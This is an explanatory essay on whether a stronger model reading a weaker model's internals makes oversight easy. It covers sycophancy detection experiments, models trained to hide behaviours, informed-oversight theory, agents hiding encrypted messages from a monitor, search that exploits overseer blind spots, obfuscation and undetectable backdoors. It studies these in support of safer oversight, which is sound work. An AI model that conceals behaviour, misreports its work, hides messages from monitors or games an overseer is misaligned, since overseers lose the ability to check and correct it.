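# Strong models overseeing the internals of weaker ones: why this is called the easy case of alignment, and what carries over to harder cases

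## What the claim says and the terms it uses

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that pursue what their developers intend. Part of that work is oversight, in which a person or another system (the overseer) judges whether a model (the subject) is safe and is doing its task as intended. The overseer can examine the subject's internals as well as its behaviour, because anyone who has a copy of a neural network can inspect every number inside it. Oversight has a reputation as the easy case of alignment when the overseer is much more capable than the subject and can read the subject's internals. That reputation rests on several separate assumptions, some more likely to hold than others.

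*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) describes a small experiment with this arrangement. It used Gemma 3 270M, a very small language model from Google with about 270 million learned numbers. Kundu trained three pairs of copies of the model on quiz questions in which the user suggests an answer. One copy in each pair was trained to give the correct answer, though it still did no better than chance on multiple-choice questions. The other learned to repeat whatever the user suggested, which is called sycophancy. Kundu then gave both copies to Claude Opus 5.5, a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day), and asked which was the sycophant and where in the network the two differed. Claude could do any arithmetic on the learned numbers but could not run either copy. It identified the sycophant in all six runs.

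The method was to multiply together the matrices of each attention head, a component that moves information from one position in a text to another, which shows what the head tends to copy. In one model of each pair, the late heads copied answer labels (A to D, 1 to 4) far more strongly, and Claude judged that model to be the sycophantic one. Its confidence stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, because an honest model also has to output a label. When Kundu also let Claude run the models on its own texts and see what each head attended to, it again got six out of six, with a mean confidence of 0.87. This time it named heads that, on 200 new prompts, did attend to the user's suggestion much more in the sycophantic model than in the honest one.

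That is an impressive result on a tiny sample. Claude named the same head in both attempts on each pair, so the fairer count is three out of three, which guessing would produce one time in eight. In the earlier study that Kundu was replicating, Takehi and colleagues reported a worse score for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's frontier model. Astra got none right in four attempts from the numbers alone, but got all three pairs right once it was shown where the heads attended. Kundu gave Claude the vocabulary and the table that links each word to the network's internal numbers. It is unclear whether Astra had the same help.

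### Internals, probes and readers

A model's internals are its weights and activations. Weights are the numbers a network learns in training, and they stay fixed afterwards. All the weights of a very small network can fit in a single long prompt. For example, a network that Kundu trained to play Atari games has 13,586. Activations are the numbers a network computes while it processes a particular input, so they change with the input. How strongly an attention head attends to each token is one kind of activation. Claude's first six verdicts on the Gemma copies used weights alone, and the other six also used a small portion of the activations.

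People can't read raw activations directly, so they use two kinds of tool to interpret them. A probe is a small classifier trained on a subject's activations to detect one property, such as whether a statement is true. It takes little compute to train, but it needs labelled examples, so someone must already know what to look for. In one test in *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues could not train probes for comparison because the data often had only three to five examples of a given attribute.

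A reader is a language model trained to answer questions in plain language about a subject's activations. The activation oracles that Karvonen and colleagues built are readers, and they work like this. The experimenters run the subject on some text and copy out its activations from a middle layer, one vector v per word or word-fragment. They write the reader a question that contains a placeholder for each vector. Early in the reader's own processing, at each placeholder, they add the subject's vector to the reader's activation h, after scaling it to the same length:

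h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The reader then answers as it would answer any question. It learned to do this from about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the instructions a model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and tasks where it predicted the words just before or after the ones whose activations it had. The reader is a tool an overseer can use. In these experiments it starts as a copy of the subject's base model, so it has no advantage over the subject in general ability.

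### A secret that never reaches the page

Output oversight means judging a model only by what it writes or does, including any reasoning it writes down. Internal oversight adds access to the model's internals. Taboo, a set of twenty models built on Google's Gemma 2 9B, illustrates the difference. Each model learned to help a user guess a secret word, such as "moon", without ever stating it. When experimenters tried directly to elicit the word, the models gave harmless replies that did not reveal it, so an overseer with only those transcripts would have to guess.

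The reader built by Karvonen and colleagues named the right word 21% of the time from the activations on the same prompts, compared with 4% for the best earlier technique that used internals. So the activations contain information that the text does not. But the reader still fails about four times in five, and it doesn't flag these failures because nobody trained it to express doubt.

Taboo also avoids a problem that *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) raises about tests of this kind. A reader can score well by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activations and then answering from that text. An overseer would then learn nothing it could not have learned by reading the transcript. In Taboo, the secret word does not appear in that text.

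Output oversight can be more effective than the example suggests, because an overseer can use unusual prompts as well as read transcripts. The best output-only method against secret-keeping models of this sort was to make the model write the user's next message, starting from words like "The secret is". The internals reader matched or beat that method on two of three kinds of secret.

### Four supposed advantages

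The general reason to look inside is simple enough. A thermostat has to store its target temperature somewhere, or it could not choose between heating and cooling. In the same way, a model that steers towards some outcome must hold information about that outcome, and must hold it before it acts. The easy case is internal oversight of a weaker subject by a stronger overseer that is itself trusted. The claim that it really is easy comes to four things:

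1. The overseer can follow any inference the subject makes.
2. The overseer can spend far more computation on a judgement than the subject spent on the act.
3. The subject is too weak to anticipate how the overseer will examine it.
4. The overseer is already trusted.

These can fail separately, so it is worth asking what supports each.

Greater ability does not guarantee that an overseer can follow the subject's inferences if it sees only outputs. *Informed oversight*, an entry in the online alignment reference Arbital, gives a Sudoku example. A weak agent solves a puzzle that has many solutions and hands over a few squares of the solution it found. The strong overseer can solve the puzzle too, but its solutions mostly differ from the agent's, and it cannot tell whether these squares belong to any solution. The overseer lacks a fact that the agent has, which is the core of what Paul Christiano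 in 2016 called the informed oversight problem. Access to the agent's thinking seems to solve this, but Arbital adds the condition that the overseer must understand something about how the agent's mind is built. An overseer may be able to follow every inference once someone has laid it out and still fail to find it among a hundred million numbers in the agent's internals.

The advantage in computation is the easiest to confirm. Kundu's twelve verdicts on the Gemma pairs cost \$5.13, or about 43 cents each. For each verdict, Claude read roughly 300,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), most of them repeats of earlier material, and wrote about 12,000. A subject answering a multiple-choice question writes little more than a label. That ratio is affordable when the overseer judges a model once, before release, but checking every action of a busy system at the same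 ratio would cost far more.

There is some evidence that weak models are bad at hiding things. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalties or opposition to AI regulation, and found that the models often confessed when asked. To make the audits realistic, they had to train the models further not to confess. For the models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then received the harsher form of this training, most of the gain from the best auditing tools disappeared. The concealment came from training and didn't require the models to outwit anyone, so a subject's weakness is less protection than it seems if anything in its training has pushed against disclosure.

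The trust in the overseer is a different sort of item from the rest, and it needs more room than a paragraph here.

### What "stronger" can mean

When a stronger model oversees a weaker one, "stronger" may refer to general ability, computing budget, or familiarity with the weaker model's representations, meaning the particular way that model encodes information in its activations. A large advantage in one does not guarantee an advantage in the others.

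*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) separates the effects of a reader's ability and its familiarity with the model it reads. Its experiments fed activations from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to readers of several sizes from the Qwen family. The largest reader, with 14 billion parameters, did best on every measure, so ability helps. But models generally read their own activations better than a reader from another family did. A Qwen reader with 4 billion parameters also recovered a good deal from models two and three times its size, which suggests that reading internals doesn't depend mainly on being the bigger model. The scores measure how closely the reader's words match a reference text, so a reader could score well yet be bad at finding a hidden aim. Still, Karvonen and colleagues cite earlier work in which Li and colleagues also found that models explain their own computations better than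 a different model can. This advantage is called privileged access, and an overseer from another family lacks it.

Familiarity also matters for tiny networks. Takehi and colleagues reported that Astra examined the weights of four game-playing networks and named the game each one played. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) objects that the prompt had told Astra what each input channel stood for, which helped it interpret everything else. Kundu used networks that read the raw memory of an Atari console, where the inputs had no such labels. Claude named Pong and Freeway every time and Breakout in four of five attempts. It never answered Ms. Pac-Man, though one reply mentioned the game as a runner-up. For Pong and Breakout, it could match the heavily weighted memory addresses to a layout it remembered from published work. For Ms. Pac-Man, it found the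 addresses that mattered but didn't remember a layout that fit them. Claude's general ability and the size of the network were the same in all four cases.

Computing budget can also change independently. The investigator in *AuditBench* was always Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It found the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat access, and in 58.0% with a tool that called on another model to write many varied prompts and ran the subject on all of them. The tool gave the investigator more attempts at the subject without making it more capable.

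### Easier than what?

"Easy" is a comparison with the reverse arrangement, in which the overseer is weaker than the model it oversees. People expect to be in that position with superhuman systems. OpenAI's *weak to strong generalization* calls humans "weak supervisors" of such models, and gives the example of a system that writes millions of lines of code that even experts could hardly understand. Researchers can't yet test humans supervising superhuman models, so they have a small model supervise a larger one instead. Anthropic's *automated alignment researchers* describes the same set-up, with a weak model as teacher and a strong one as pupil, and notes that in the worst case the pupil ends up only as good as its teacher. An overseer that knows more than its subject and can look inside it is plainly in a better position than a weak supervisor.

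"Easy" means only that the overseer is better placed, not that the problem is solved. The 58.0% in *AuditBench* was scored generously, since the investigator submits ten guesses and succeeds if any one of them is right. The tool behind that score didn't use internals. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools which read or altered activations helped on some subjects but did worse overall than the best prompting tools. Haiku 4.5 is far from the strongest overseer available in late 2026, and the subjects, mostly versions of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, are fairly capable, so a wider gap in capability might well raise the score.

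### Why trust is an assumption

None of these experiments tests whether the overseer reports its findings truthfully, and they don't need to. Kundu knew which Gemma copy was the sycophant, so a false report from Claude would have counted as a wrong answer. When an overseer examines a model in real use, there is no known answer to check its report against, so a dishonest "nothing found" looks the same as an honest one. The overseer's greater ability makes this worse, because the better it understands the weaker model, the more convincing a false account it could give.

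*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, states that handing safety work over to AIs will go well only if those AIs are not scheming against people and are sufficiently aligned. Somebody has to establish that an overseer meets these conditions before relying on its verdicts. If the overseer is too capable for humans to check, the humans who vouch for it are weak supervisors of a strong model, so the easy case then includes the hard one.

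The same post recommends deferring only to AIs a little more capable than the work requires. This is in tension with the rest of the claim, because three of the supposed advantages grow with the gap between overseer and subject and so favor the strongest overseer available, while the need to trust the overseer favors the weakest one that can do the job. Auditing chains, in which each model earns trust and then audits its successor, still need a first overseer that people trust for some other reason.

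## The theoretical case for oversight by a stronger model

An overseer that people trust may still be unable to judge the subject well, even if it is much stronger than the subject. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, worked through this problem in two posts from February and March 2016. He considers training rather than a one-off audit. The subject takes an action, the overseer scores it, and training adjusts the subject so that its later actions score higher. Christiano and the rest of this literature call the subject an agent because it chooses actions. The fairly modest aim is for the score to lead the agent to make its best effort, meaning that it picks whatever action looks best given everything it knows.

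### An overseer that has all the agent's evidence

Christiano starts with perfect reasoners, who draw every conclusion that their evidence allows. Say the agent has evidence x and the overseer has evidence y. The overseer's evidence is strictly finer than the agent's if y settles everything that x settles and something more besides. Write U(a) for how good action a really is. The overseer may not know U(a) exactly, so its score is the expected value given its evidence:

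S(a) = E[U(a) | y]

The agent doesn't know y, so it can't tell in advance what score it will get. It can only average over the things the overseer might know, weighting each by its probability given x:

E[S(a) | x] = Σ_y P(y | x) · E[U(a) | y] = E[U(a) | x]

The last step works because y already contains x, so averaging the overseer's estimates over every possible y gives the estimate based on x alone, which is the agent's own estimate of how good the action is. The action with the highest expected score is therefore the one the agent has most reason to think best, and training on the score produces the agent's best effort.

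For example, suppose action a scores 1 if a hidden bit is 1 and 0 if the bit is 0, while action b always scores 0.6. The overseer can see the bit, but the agent can't and gives it a 70% chance of being 1. The agent expects 0.7 from a and 0.6 from b, so it picks a, which is the right choice given what it knows. The overseer will still give it a zero three times in ten, but this doesn't distort the training, because the average score weights those zeros by their true probability.

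If the roles are swapped, the agent sees the bit and the overseer has only the 70% estimate. The overseer has to score a at 0.7 and b at 0.6 whatever the bit is, so the agent learns to pick a every time, even when it knows that a is worth nothing. This training gets 0.70 on average, while an agent that used the bit to pick the better action would get 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88. The overseer can't fix this by treating the agent's choice as evidence about the bit. If picking a earned extra credit as a sign that the bit was 1, the agent would pick a whatever the bit was, and its choice would give the overseer no information.

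A single missing bit caused that loss, and the overseer would lose just as much even if it knew a thousand other things that the agent didn't. The result holds only if the overseer knows everything the agent knows, whereas people who call an overseer "stronger" usually mean only that it is smarter or knows more in total.

### What a search turns up

If the overseer and the agent were both perfect reasoners, the overseer would only need a copy of everything the agent had observed. Real reasoners run out of time before they have drawn every conclusion. An agent that spends its time on one small question can end up knowing things about it that a much more capable overseer never worked out. So a smarter overseer doesn't necessarily meet Arbital's requirement, which is that the overseer's score be an efficient estimate of the action's value relative to the agent. This roughly means that the agent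 can't see any way in which the estimate is off.

Search makes the problem much worse. Imagine a very good overseer that misjudges only one action in a million, but when it does, it scores a bad action above every good one. If the agent proposes the first action that comes up, the overseer will almost certainly judge it correctly. If the agent instead considers a million actions and proposes the one that will score best, the chance that at least one of them is misjudged is

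1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

and one is enough, because that action beats all the others. With ten million candidates the chance is above 99.99%. The overseer's error rate is the same as before, but the search has picked out the errors. An overseer ten times as accurate would still fail in nearly 10% of the million-action searches, and a tenfold larger search would bring the failure rate back to 63%.

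This arithmetic assumes the agent can predict its scores perfectly, which no real agent can. But training on a score makes the agent better at predicting it, so the assumption becomes more accurate as training goes on.

After a search like this, the agent has information that the overseer lacks, since its own computation produced the action and rejected the alternatives. The overseer sees only the chosen action, which looks excellent, and can't tell whether it is excellent or whether the agent, after a million attempts, found one of the overseer's blind spots.

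### Easy to make, hard to check

Some bad actions are much easier to carry out than to detect. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes a system trained to write original novels. Even if the system is much less intelligent than the human who judges it, it can copy an existing book and use a simple rewording scheme to defeat a text search. Anyone who compared the two books would notice, but the judge doesn't know which book to check. In a library of a million books, about twenty yes-or-no answers would identify the right one, since 2²⁰ is just over a million. Without those answers, the judge may have to make a million comparisons.

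The partial Sudoku described earlier has the same structure, with the rest of the grid as the missing knowledge. Given the whole grid, the overseer only has to check that every row, column and box contains each number once. The example only works for very large grids, which no known method always solves quickly. On an ordinary nine-by-nine puzzle, a computer could enter the agent's squares as extra clues and solve it almost at once.

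A toy model from cryptography avoids this weakness. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Cryptographers often idealise such a function as an oracle O, a black box that returns a fixed, random-looking string for each query and reveals nothing else. In Arbital's version, the agent should output a string y that equals O(111x) for some x. The agent can choose any x, put three ones in front of it and query the oracle once. The overseer has only y, so it has to check it by trying values of x one by one. If x has n bits, that can take 2ⁿ queries. An overseer a million times faster can handle about twenty more bits, but the agent can cancel that advantage by making x twenty bits longer, which takes almost no extra work. If the agent hands over x, however, the overseer can check the answer with a single query.

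The reverse task is harder. The agent should output a string that does *not* equal O(111x) for any short x. An honest agent picks a string at random but has no short proof that it did. If the agent cheats, it has an x that would prove it cheated, but it has every reason to withhold it.

In a more vivid version from Taylor and colleagues, system A draws pictures of cats, and system B has to make sure that A isn't hiding messages for system C in the least significant bits of the image, the faint noise that ought to be random. A encrypts its messages with C's public key, so only C, which holds the private key, can read them. B can be far more intelligent than A and still be unable to tell a message from noise. It therefore has to give both kinds of picture the same score, which leaves A with no incentive to draw pictures without messages.

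A comment below the Arbital entry explains why the examples differ. In the Sudoku and the first oracle task, the agent can justify its answer, so the overseer can simply reward it for doing so. In the other two, there is no short proof that a good output is good, but there is a proof that a bad output is bad, and the overseer has to get the agent to give that proof against its own output. According to the comment, realistic cases will have many arguments on both sides.

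An overseer could also refuse to approve anything it doesn't understand. When a forum commenter suggested this, Christiano replied that some actions work well for reasons that are very hard to discover. Ruling them out greatly limits what the agent can do, and developers who don't accept that limit will build more capable systems. The rule is also hard to apply, because almost any action has some consequences the overseer understands and others it doesn't.

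### What access to internals is meant to repair

The argument for internal oversight relies on the fact that, in all these examples, the agent's computation contains the fact the overseer lacks. The agent can't copy a book without using it, and it can't compute O(111x) without x. A weak agent takes a limited number of steps to reach a conclusion. Those steps, written out in order, form a justification no longer than the agent's own computation, so a stronger overseer has time to check them all. If the overseer can read them, its knowledge again includes the agent's, and something close to the result for perfect reasoners holds.

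Access to internals helps even when the agent can't offer a proof. An honest agent can't show from the picture alone that its low-order bits are noise, but the record of its computation shows where the bits came from, and a random number generator looks different from an encryption step that uses C's key. Arbital mentions a narrower remedy, rewarding the agent for generating its output in a provably random way, and notes that this doesn't seem to extend to very different problems. Reading the computation isn't limited to problems where the output can be provably random.

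The overseer also doesn't have to reverse-engineer the whole agent. In a later discussion, Christiano said that the overseer needs to know what facts the agent knows, which is less than fully understanding what it is doing. His example was linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. Running a regression is much easier than designing the same model by hand, but the resulting model probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks. So a person can be well placed to oversee a model they could not have designed.

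The argument is weaker for what the agent learned in training. An inference the agent makes while choosing an action leaves a short trail of steps, but training adjusts the weights over an enormous amount of data and can leave the agent with an accurate hunch that actions of a certain kind tend to go well. The overseer may be able to see that the agent relied on the hunch without seeing any reason to think it true, because the evidence for it is spread across the training data.

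In Christiano's version of the plagiarism example, the agent produces original art. The overseer can check which other artworks the agent looked up through attention or an external memory, but it needs new techniques to detect artworks memorised in the agent's weights. A commenter proposed giving the overseer the same training data to study. Christiano answered that the overseer could look for patterns in the data, but would have no guarantee of capturing everything the agent had learned from it. Some computations may also be impossible for any overseer to understand, however capable.

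The claim that a weak agent's conclusions have short justifications looks solid for step-by-step reasoning but doubtful for learned intuitions, which neural networks rely on heavily.

An overseer that does all this reading also takes a lot of compute, so Christiano proposes using it sparingly. If the overseer takes ten times as much compute to run as the agent, it should score fewer than one action in ten, and the agent has to learn from those scores. The same commenter asked whether an agent trained this way could compete with one that has every action scored by a method that uses little compute. That depends on how much an agent can learn from occasional scores, which the theory doesn't settle.

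### Approval against disclosure

An overseer that can't read internals has to rely on what the agent reports. Christiano suggested training the agent to produce a report along with each action. Taylor and colleagues explain that, for the novel, the report could list the books the story refers to or copies from. The report should be as informative as possible, even when that ruins the agent's chance of a good score.

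The proposed reward gives the agent conflicting incentives. In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders describes it as the sum of the overseer's evaluation of the action and a measure of how informative the explanation is. When a good explanation would lower the evaluation, the agent can increase one term only by decreasing the other.

In a made-up example, an honest novel scores 0.6, and a copied one scores 0.9 if the overseer doesn't notice the copying. If the agent admits the copying, the novel scores 0.1 plus a bonus for the admission. The agent does best by copying and saying nothing if the bonus is below 0.8, and by copying and confessing if it is above 0.8, so the honest novel is never the best choice. Paying the bonus for a report of "no sources" as well doesn't help, because the silent copier can file the same report. The comment below the Arbital entry warns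 that an agent that chooses the action and also earns a reward for information ends up choosing actions that give it a lot to disclose.

It is also hard to decide what form the report should take, since a list of books would not expose a hidden message. Taylor and colleagues ask what kind of report would be open-ended enough to reveal plagiarism, hidden messages and a third offence that nobody had thought of, but they do not answer the question.

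Reading the model's internals would avoid the conflict, because the overseer would no longer have to reward confessions. Suppose the overseer detects copying with probability q, and a detected copy scores 0.1. Copying then scores 0.9 − 0.8q on average, which is less than the honest score of 0.6 when q is above 0.375. With these numbers, the overseer could miss more than half of all copies and still remove the incentive to copy.

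A harsher penalty would allow an even worse detector. Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, offers a solution that assumes the overseer can specify a set of possible pieces of advice that always includes at least one that would expose the concealment, and that the agent correctly models the changed rewards. The second assumption matters most when detection is rare. If the overseer catches copying one time in a thousand, a penalty of about 300 cancels the gain in the example above. If it catches copying one time in a billion, the penalty has to be about 300 million, and an agent that trains on a few million novels will almost certainly never incur it, so the penalty would influence the agent only if the agent worked out that it existed.

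These calculations also assume that the agent can't tell which copies will slip through. Taylor and colleagues consider a method unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on the system not knowing some fact that it could discover. A subject much weaker than its overseer may never discover which copies will slip through, so the assumption is more reasonable in the easy case than in harder ones.

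### An attack that nobody planned

An agent that wants a high score may try to exploit flaws in the overseer's judgement. The agent has an attacker's advantage, because it only has to find one weak point while the overseer must guard them all. Christiano's main hope was that the overseer could be smarter than the agent and see some of its thinking. If the overseer sees the agent settle on an attack, it can concentrate on defending against that one. It can also inspect the action before anyone carries it out.

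A forum commenter objected that the attack might come from the training process instead. Training tries many variations and keeps whatever scores well, so it could select an agent that triggers a flaw in the overseer's evaluation while thinking about something unrelated. The agent would never think about how to fool the overseer.

This is the million-action search again, except that training now does the searching. The objection is serious because an overseer with all of the agent's knowledge can still make the mistake. To avoid it, the overseer would need the information that this line of thought triggers a flaw in the overseer's own judgement, which isn't in the agent's internals.

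In a related exchange, Christiano suggested keeping the agent close to an imitation of the overseer, so that training can't push it far towards strange actions that score well. A simple version would choose at random from the top thousandth of the actions that the imitation might propose. If the overseer misjudges one in a million of those proposed actions, the agent picks a misjudged one at most one time in a thousand, compared with 63% of the time for the full search. But the agent gives up the best actions that a full search would find. Christiano called such measures "tricky but maybe helpful".

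His larger point was that the overseer's weak points need fixing anyway, because searching many actions for the highest-rated one is a good algorithm that a competitive system will have to use after training as well as during it. He mostly hoped to fix them by making the overseer itself more secure. The commenter replied that a search run by the overseer is probably safer than one run by training, because the overseer can adapt the search to the situation. It can decide how many candidates to try and how to avoid those that might trigger a flaw, whereas designers have to set the limits on a training process in advance.

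Another researcher defended internal oversight more directly. Because training changes a model gradually, the researcher argued, an overseer that inspects saved versions could catch an attack while it was still developing and restart from an earlier version. An overseer that was merely unsure about a model could send it back for training until it was easier to read. The commenter answered that even a crude training process, given enough computing power, might eventually find every possible attack. When asked what looking for attacks would involve, the researcher called it the hard part and "a very open question".

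### Two verdicts

Christiano thought that the informed oversight problem was tractable and that it might contain the whole difficulty of alignment.

The case for tractability is that the overseer starts with nearly every advantage. In the examples, it fails because it lacks one small fact that the agent's own computation contains. Researchers can use the weak models they already have to study how the overseer could get that fact.

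The other conclusion follows from how much a full solution would provide. Christiano later described informed oversight as the ability to work out everything the agent knows about how good a proposed action is. He considered this a prerequisite both for giving an agent the right incentives through rewards and for adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that make a model behave unacceptably and train that behaviour away. An overseer has to recognise such behaviour before anyone can remove it. Developers with informed oversight would still need an overseer stronger than each new agent, which Christiano hoped to get by amplification, giving a model more time, copies or tools. They would also need to protect the overseer from flaws that training might exploit.

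Which verdict is closer to the truth probably depends on how much of an agent's knowledge comes from reasoning that an overseer can follow. If most of it does, the problem is largely building good tools for reading models. If most of it consists of patterns stored in the weights during training, the overseer has to recover what the agent learned from its data, which may be no easier than alignment as a whole. Christiano himself acknowledged that there might be "some inherent limitations on delegation".

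By the end of 2016 he no longer considered informed oversight the most serious problem facing his approach. One reader took this to mean that other parts of the approach had come to look harder, such as getting a model to behave acceptably in situations unlike its training, and not that informed oversight had become easier.

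## Where even a very large advantage fails in theory and in small networks

Access to a subject's internals helps an overseer only if it can understand them. Christiano argued that even an overseer much stronger than the subject may struggle to do so, because training shapes the subject's representations to serve its task and doesn't reward it for being easy to read. Adding a separate explainer model to study the subject and report what it knows may not help, since the explainer starts from the same numbers as the overseer and may find them just as opaque.

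A little algebra shows how loosely a task fixes the way a network encodes things. Suppose one layer multiplies its input x by a matrix A, and the next layer multiplies the result by a matrix B. Take any invertible matrix R, and replace A with RA and B with BR⁻¹. The output stays the same for every input:

(BR⁻¹)(RA)x = BAx

The activations between the two layers change from Ax to RAx, and R can mix every quantity the network tracks with every other. The subject model can use any such mixture because training fitted its later layers to the output of its earlier ones. An outside explainer has had no such training, which may be part of why models have privileged access to their own computation. Nonlinear steps between layers rule out some of these mixtures, but not all.

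With enough examples in which it already knew the underlying quantities, the explainer could undo this kind of mixing by using ordinary regression to work out R. But cryptographers have designed scrambling that they think no explainer could undo.

### Programs that resist every reader

An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is very hard to understand. The most relevant kind here is indistinguishability obfuscation. It guarantees that if two programs have the same length and give the same output on every input, and one of them is obfuscated, no efficient algorithm can tell which one it was noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

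One program might pick its moves by following a list of rules, while another works out which move its examiners want to see and plays that. If the two programs make the same move in every situation, their obfuscated versions look alike, so an overseer can't tell which kind of reasoning it is looking at.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, says that most cryptographers believe such obfuscation is possible. It adds that the technique would work on the algorithm inside a neural network and would hide everything except the program's input-output behaviour. This guarantee is slightly too strong, because some contrived programs reveal more than that however anyone rewrites them. The belief that such obfuscation is possible also rests, like nearly all cryptography, on unproven assumptions that certain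 mathematical problems are hard.

A more capable overseer gains little against this kind of protection. As with the one-way functions described earlier, making the secret slightly longer cancels the overseer's speed advantage.

Obfuscation hides how a program works but leaves its outputs visible. An overseer that could try every input wouldn't need to understand the program. Obfuscation is dangerous when the bad behaviour appears only on inputs that nobody would think to try.

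### Backdoors with a key

A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets whoever holds a key change a model's output. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to sell approvals later. It would tell a customer to change a few digits of the application, perhaps the last digits of the amount requested, and the model would approve the loan.

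The paper defines an undetectable backdoor by comparing two training procedures. The first trains normally and produces a classifier h, which outputs +1 or −1. The second plants a backdoor and produces a classifier h̃ together with a key. Anyone with the key can slightly change any input x to get an input x′ with the opposite output, h̃(x′) = −h̃(x). The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell h̃ from h. The strength of this guarantee depends on how much access the algorithm has to the classifier, and the paper proves results for two levels of access.

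If the bank can only submit applications and see the answers, the company can put a backdoor into any model. The company uses a digital signature scheme, in which only the holder of a secret key can sign a message but anyone can check the signature. The altered model checks whether the application contains a valid signature and, if so, changes its answer. Without the key, no one can feasibly find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. The proof assumes only that secure signatures exist. It does not cover a bank that reads the weights, where the checking mechanism may be visible, so access to internals could help.

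The stronger result covers a bank that has the architecture, the weights and the training data. It applies to two simple kinds of network. One uses random Fourier features, a method that passes the data through a layer of random numbers and trains only what comes after it. The other has a single hidden layer of random weights. In both, the company runs the honest training algorithm on the honest data and tampers only with the random numbers, which it draws from a distribution that contains a secret pattern. Whoever holds the key can use the pattern to nudge an input so that the answer flips. The bank can't find the pattern even if the company shows it the random numbers.

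The proof for random Fourier features assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case. The proof for the single-hidden-layer network assumes that it is hard to find a group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random graph. Both also assume that the company controls the randomness and that the bank's detector runs efficiently. Neither proof covers a language model with dozens of trained layers, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave other popular training methods as an open question.

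Because this kind of tampering depends on randomness, the bank can prevent it by supplying the random numbers and verifying that the company ran the agreed algorithm. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this works when the company provides only computing power. It is much harder to arrange when the bank is also paying for expertise and doesn't know the right training procedure.

### When a defender can win

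In 2024 the Alignment Research Center published a more general treatment of the problem, partly because backdoors are analogous to deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned model behaves well during training while having other aims, much as a backdoored model behaves well until the trigger appears. Hilton and Mark Xu explained the analogy in a companion post, "Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment".

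*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) requires the attacker's strategy to work for a trigger chosen at random, so the attacker can't win just by picking the one input that a particular defence handles badly. Whether defence is possible then depends on the class of functions the model could represent.

With unlimited computing power, defending against a backdoor is exactly as hard as learning. It is easy to see why a class of functions that can be learned can also be defended. A defender who can learn any function in the class from ordinary examples will end up with a clean copy of the model, because the backdoor affects so few inputs that the examples will almost never include one. The defender then compares the two models' answers on any suspicious input. The clean copy may be wrong on a few inputs, but a trigger chosen at random is unlikely to be among them.

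With limited computing power, defence is strictly easier than learning, so a defender can protect some functions that it can't learn. But defence is impossible for classes of functions rich enough to support obfuscation. A large enough neural network can imitate any circuit, so neural networks in general are almost certainly that rich, and no defence can work for all of them. This doesn't show how many of the networks that people actually train are impossible to defend.

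### Gradient descent has no key

An obvious objection is that the theorems depend on someone deliberately designing the hiding place. Modern networks are trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce error on training examples, and there is little reason to expect this process to produce a cryptographic lock by accident.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, turns part of this reply into a theorem. It concerns backdoors that an attacker installs by poisoning the training data, which means adding examples that teach the model to misbehave whenever an input meets some secret condition V. The attacker gives a training procedure a labelled sample S, in which each input is marked as a trigger or not, and gets back a model. Let B be a test of whether the backdoor fires on a given input x. Then

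h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

is a classifier that predicts V, and its error rate is no higher than the worse of the model's two error rates, on triggers and on other inputs. In other words, installing the backdoor is a way of learning V. A defender with an equally large labelled sample can run the same procedure and get an equally good classifier. If V is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn, the attacker can't install it this way either.

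Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two triggers of the same mathematical form. The attacker's and defender's success rose together when the secret was a single position in the input, but both stayed at chance when recovering the secret meant solving a problem cryptographers believe is hard. No set-up produced a backdoor that worked for the attacker and resisted the defender.

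The theorem assumes that the condition reaches the model only through the labels. The attacker can't choose the starting weights or the random numbers to suit V, and the training inputs must come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor will be used. The result therefore doesn't contradict Goldwasser and colleagues, whose attacker tampers with the randomness. Kaneko also cites Draguns and colleagues, who write the mechanism directly into the weights.

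The assumption that the defender already has labelled examples of triggers is more troublesome for an overseer, who is checking an unfamiliar model to find out whether any triggers exist. The "reconstruction" is also weaker than it sounds, because it is a second network that fires on the same inputs. A defender who can recognise the bad output already has such a network in the backdoored model. Kaneko separates reconstruction from detecting a backdoor or producing a trigger. So the theorem supports the claim that training on examples won't build a cryptographic lock, but it doesn't give the overseer a way to interpret what training does build.

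According to the personal account from the Alignment Research Center, gradient descent has heavily optimised a model's parameters to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them. This can happen without anyone intending it, because retraining a model whenever an overseer finds a flaw removes only the flaws that the overseer can read.

### Ten parameters, then 432

If trained networks are readable when nobody is hiding anything, very small ones should be easy to read. A person's advantage over such a network could hardly be larger, since they can do its task at a glance, print all its weights on a page and run it as many times as they like.

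The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, released in 2026, is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple task. Researchers had earlier tried to fully understand small networks that match brackets or do modular addition (addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock). The Center doesn't think the field is close to fully understanding the AlgZoo networks, at least by its strict standard.

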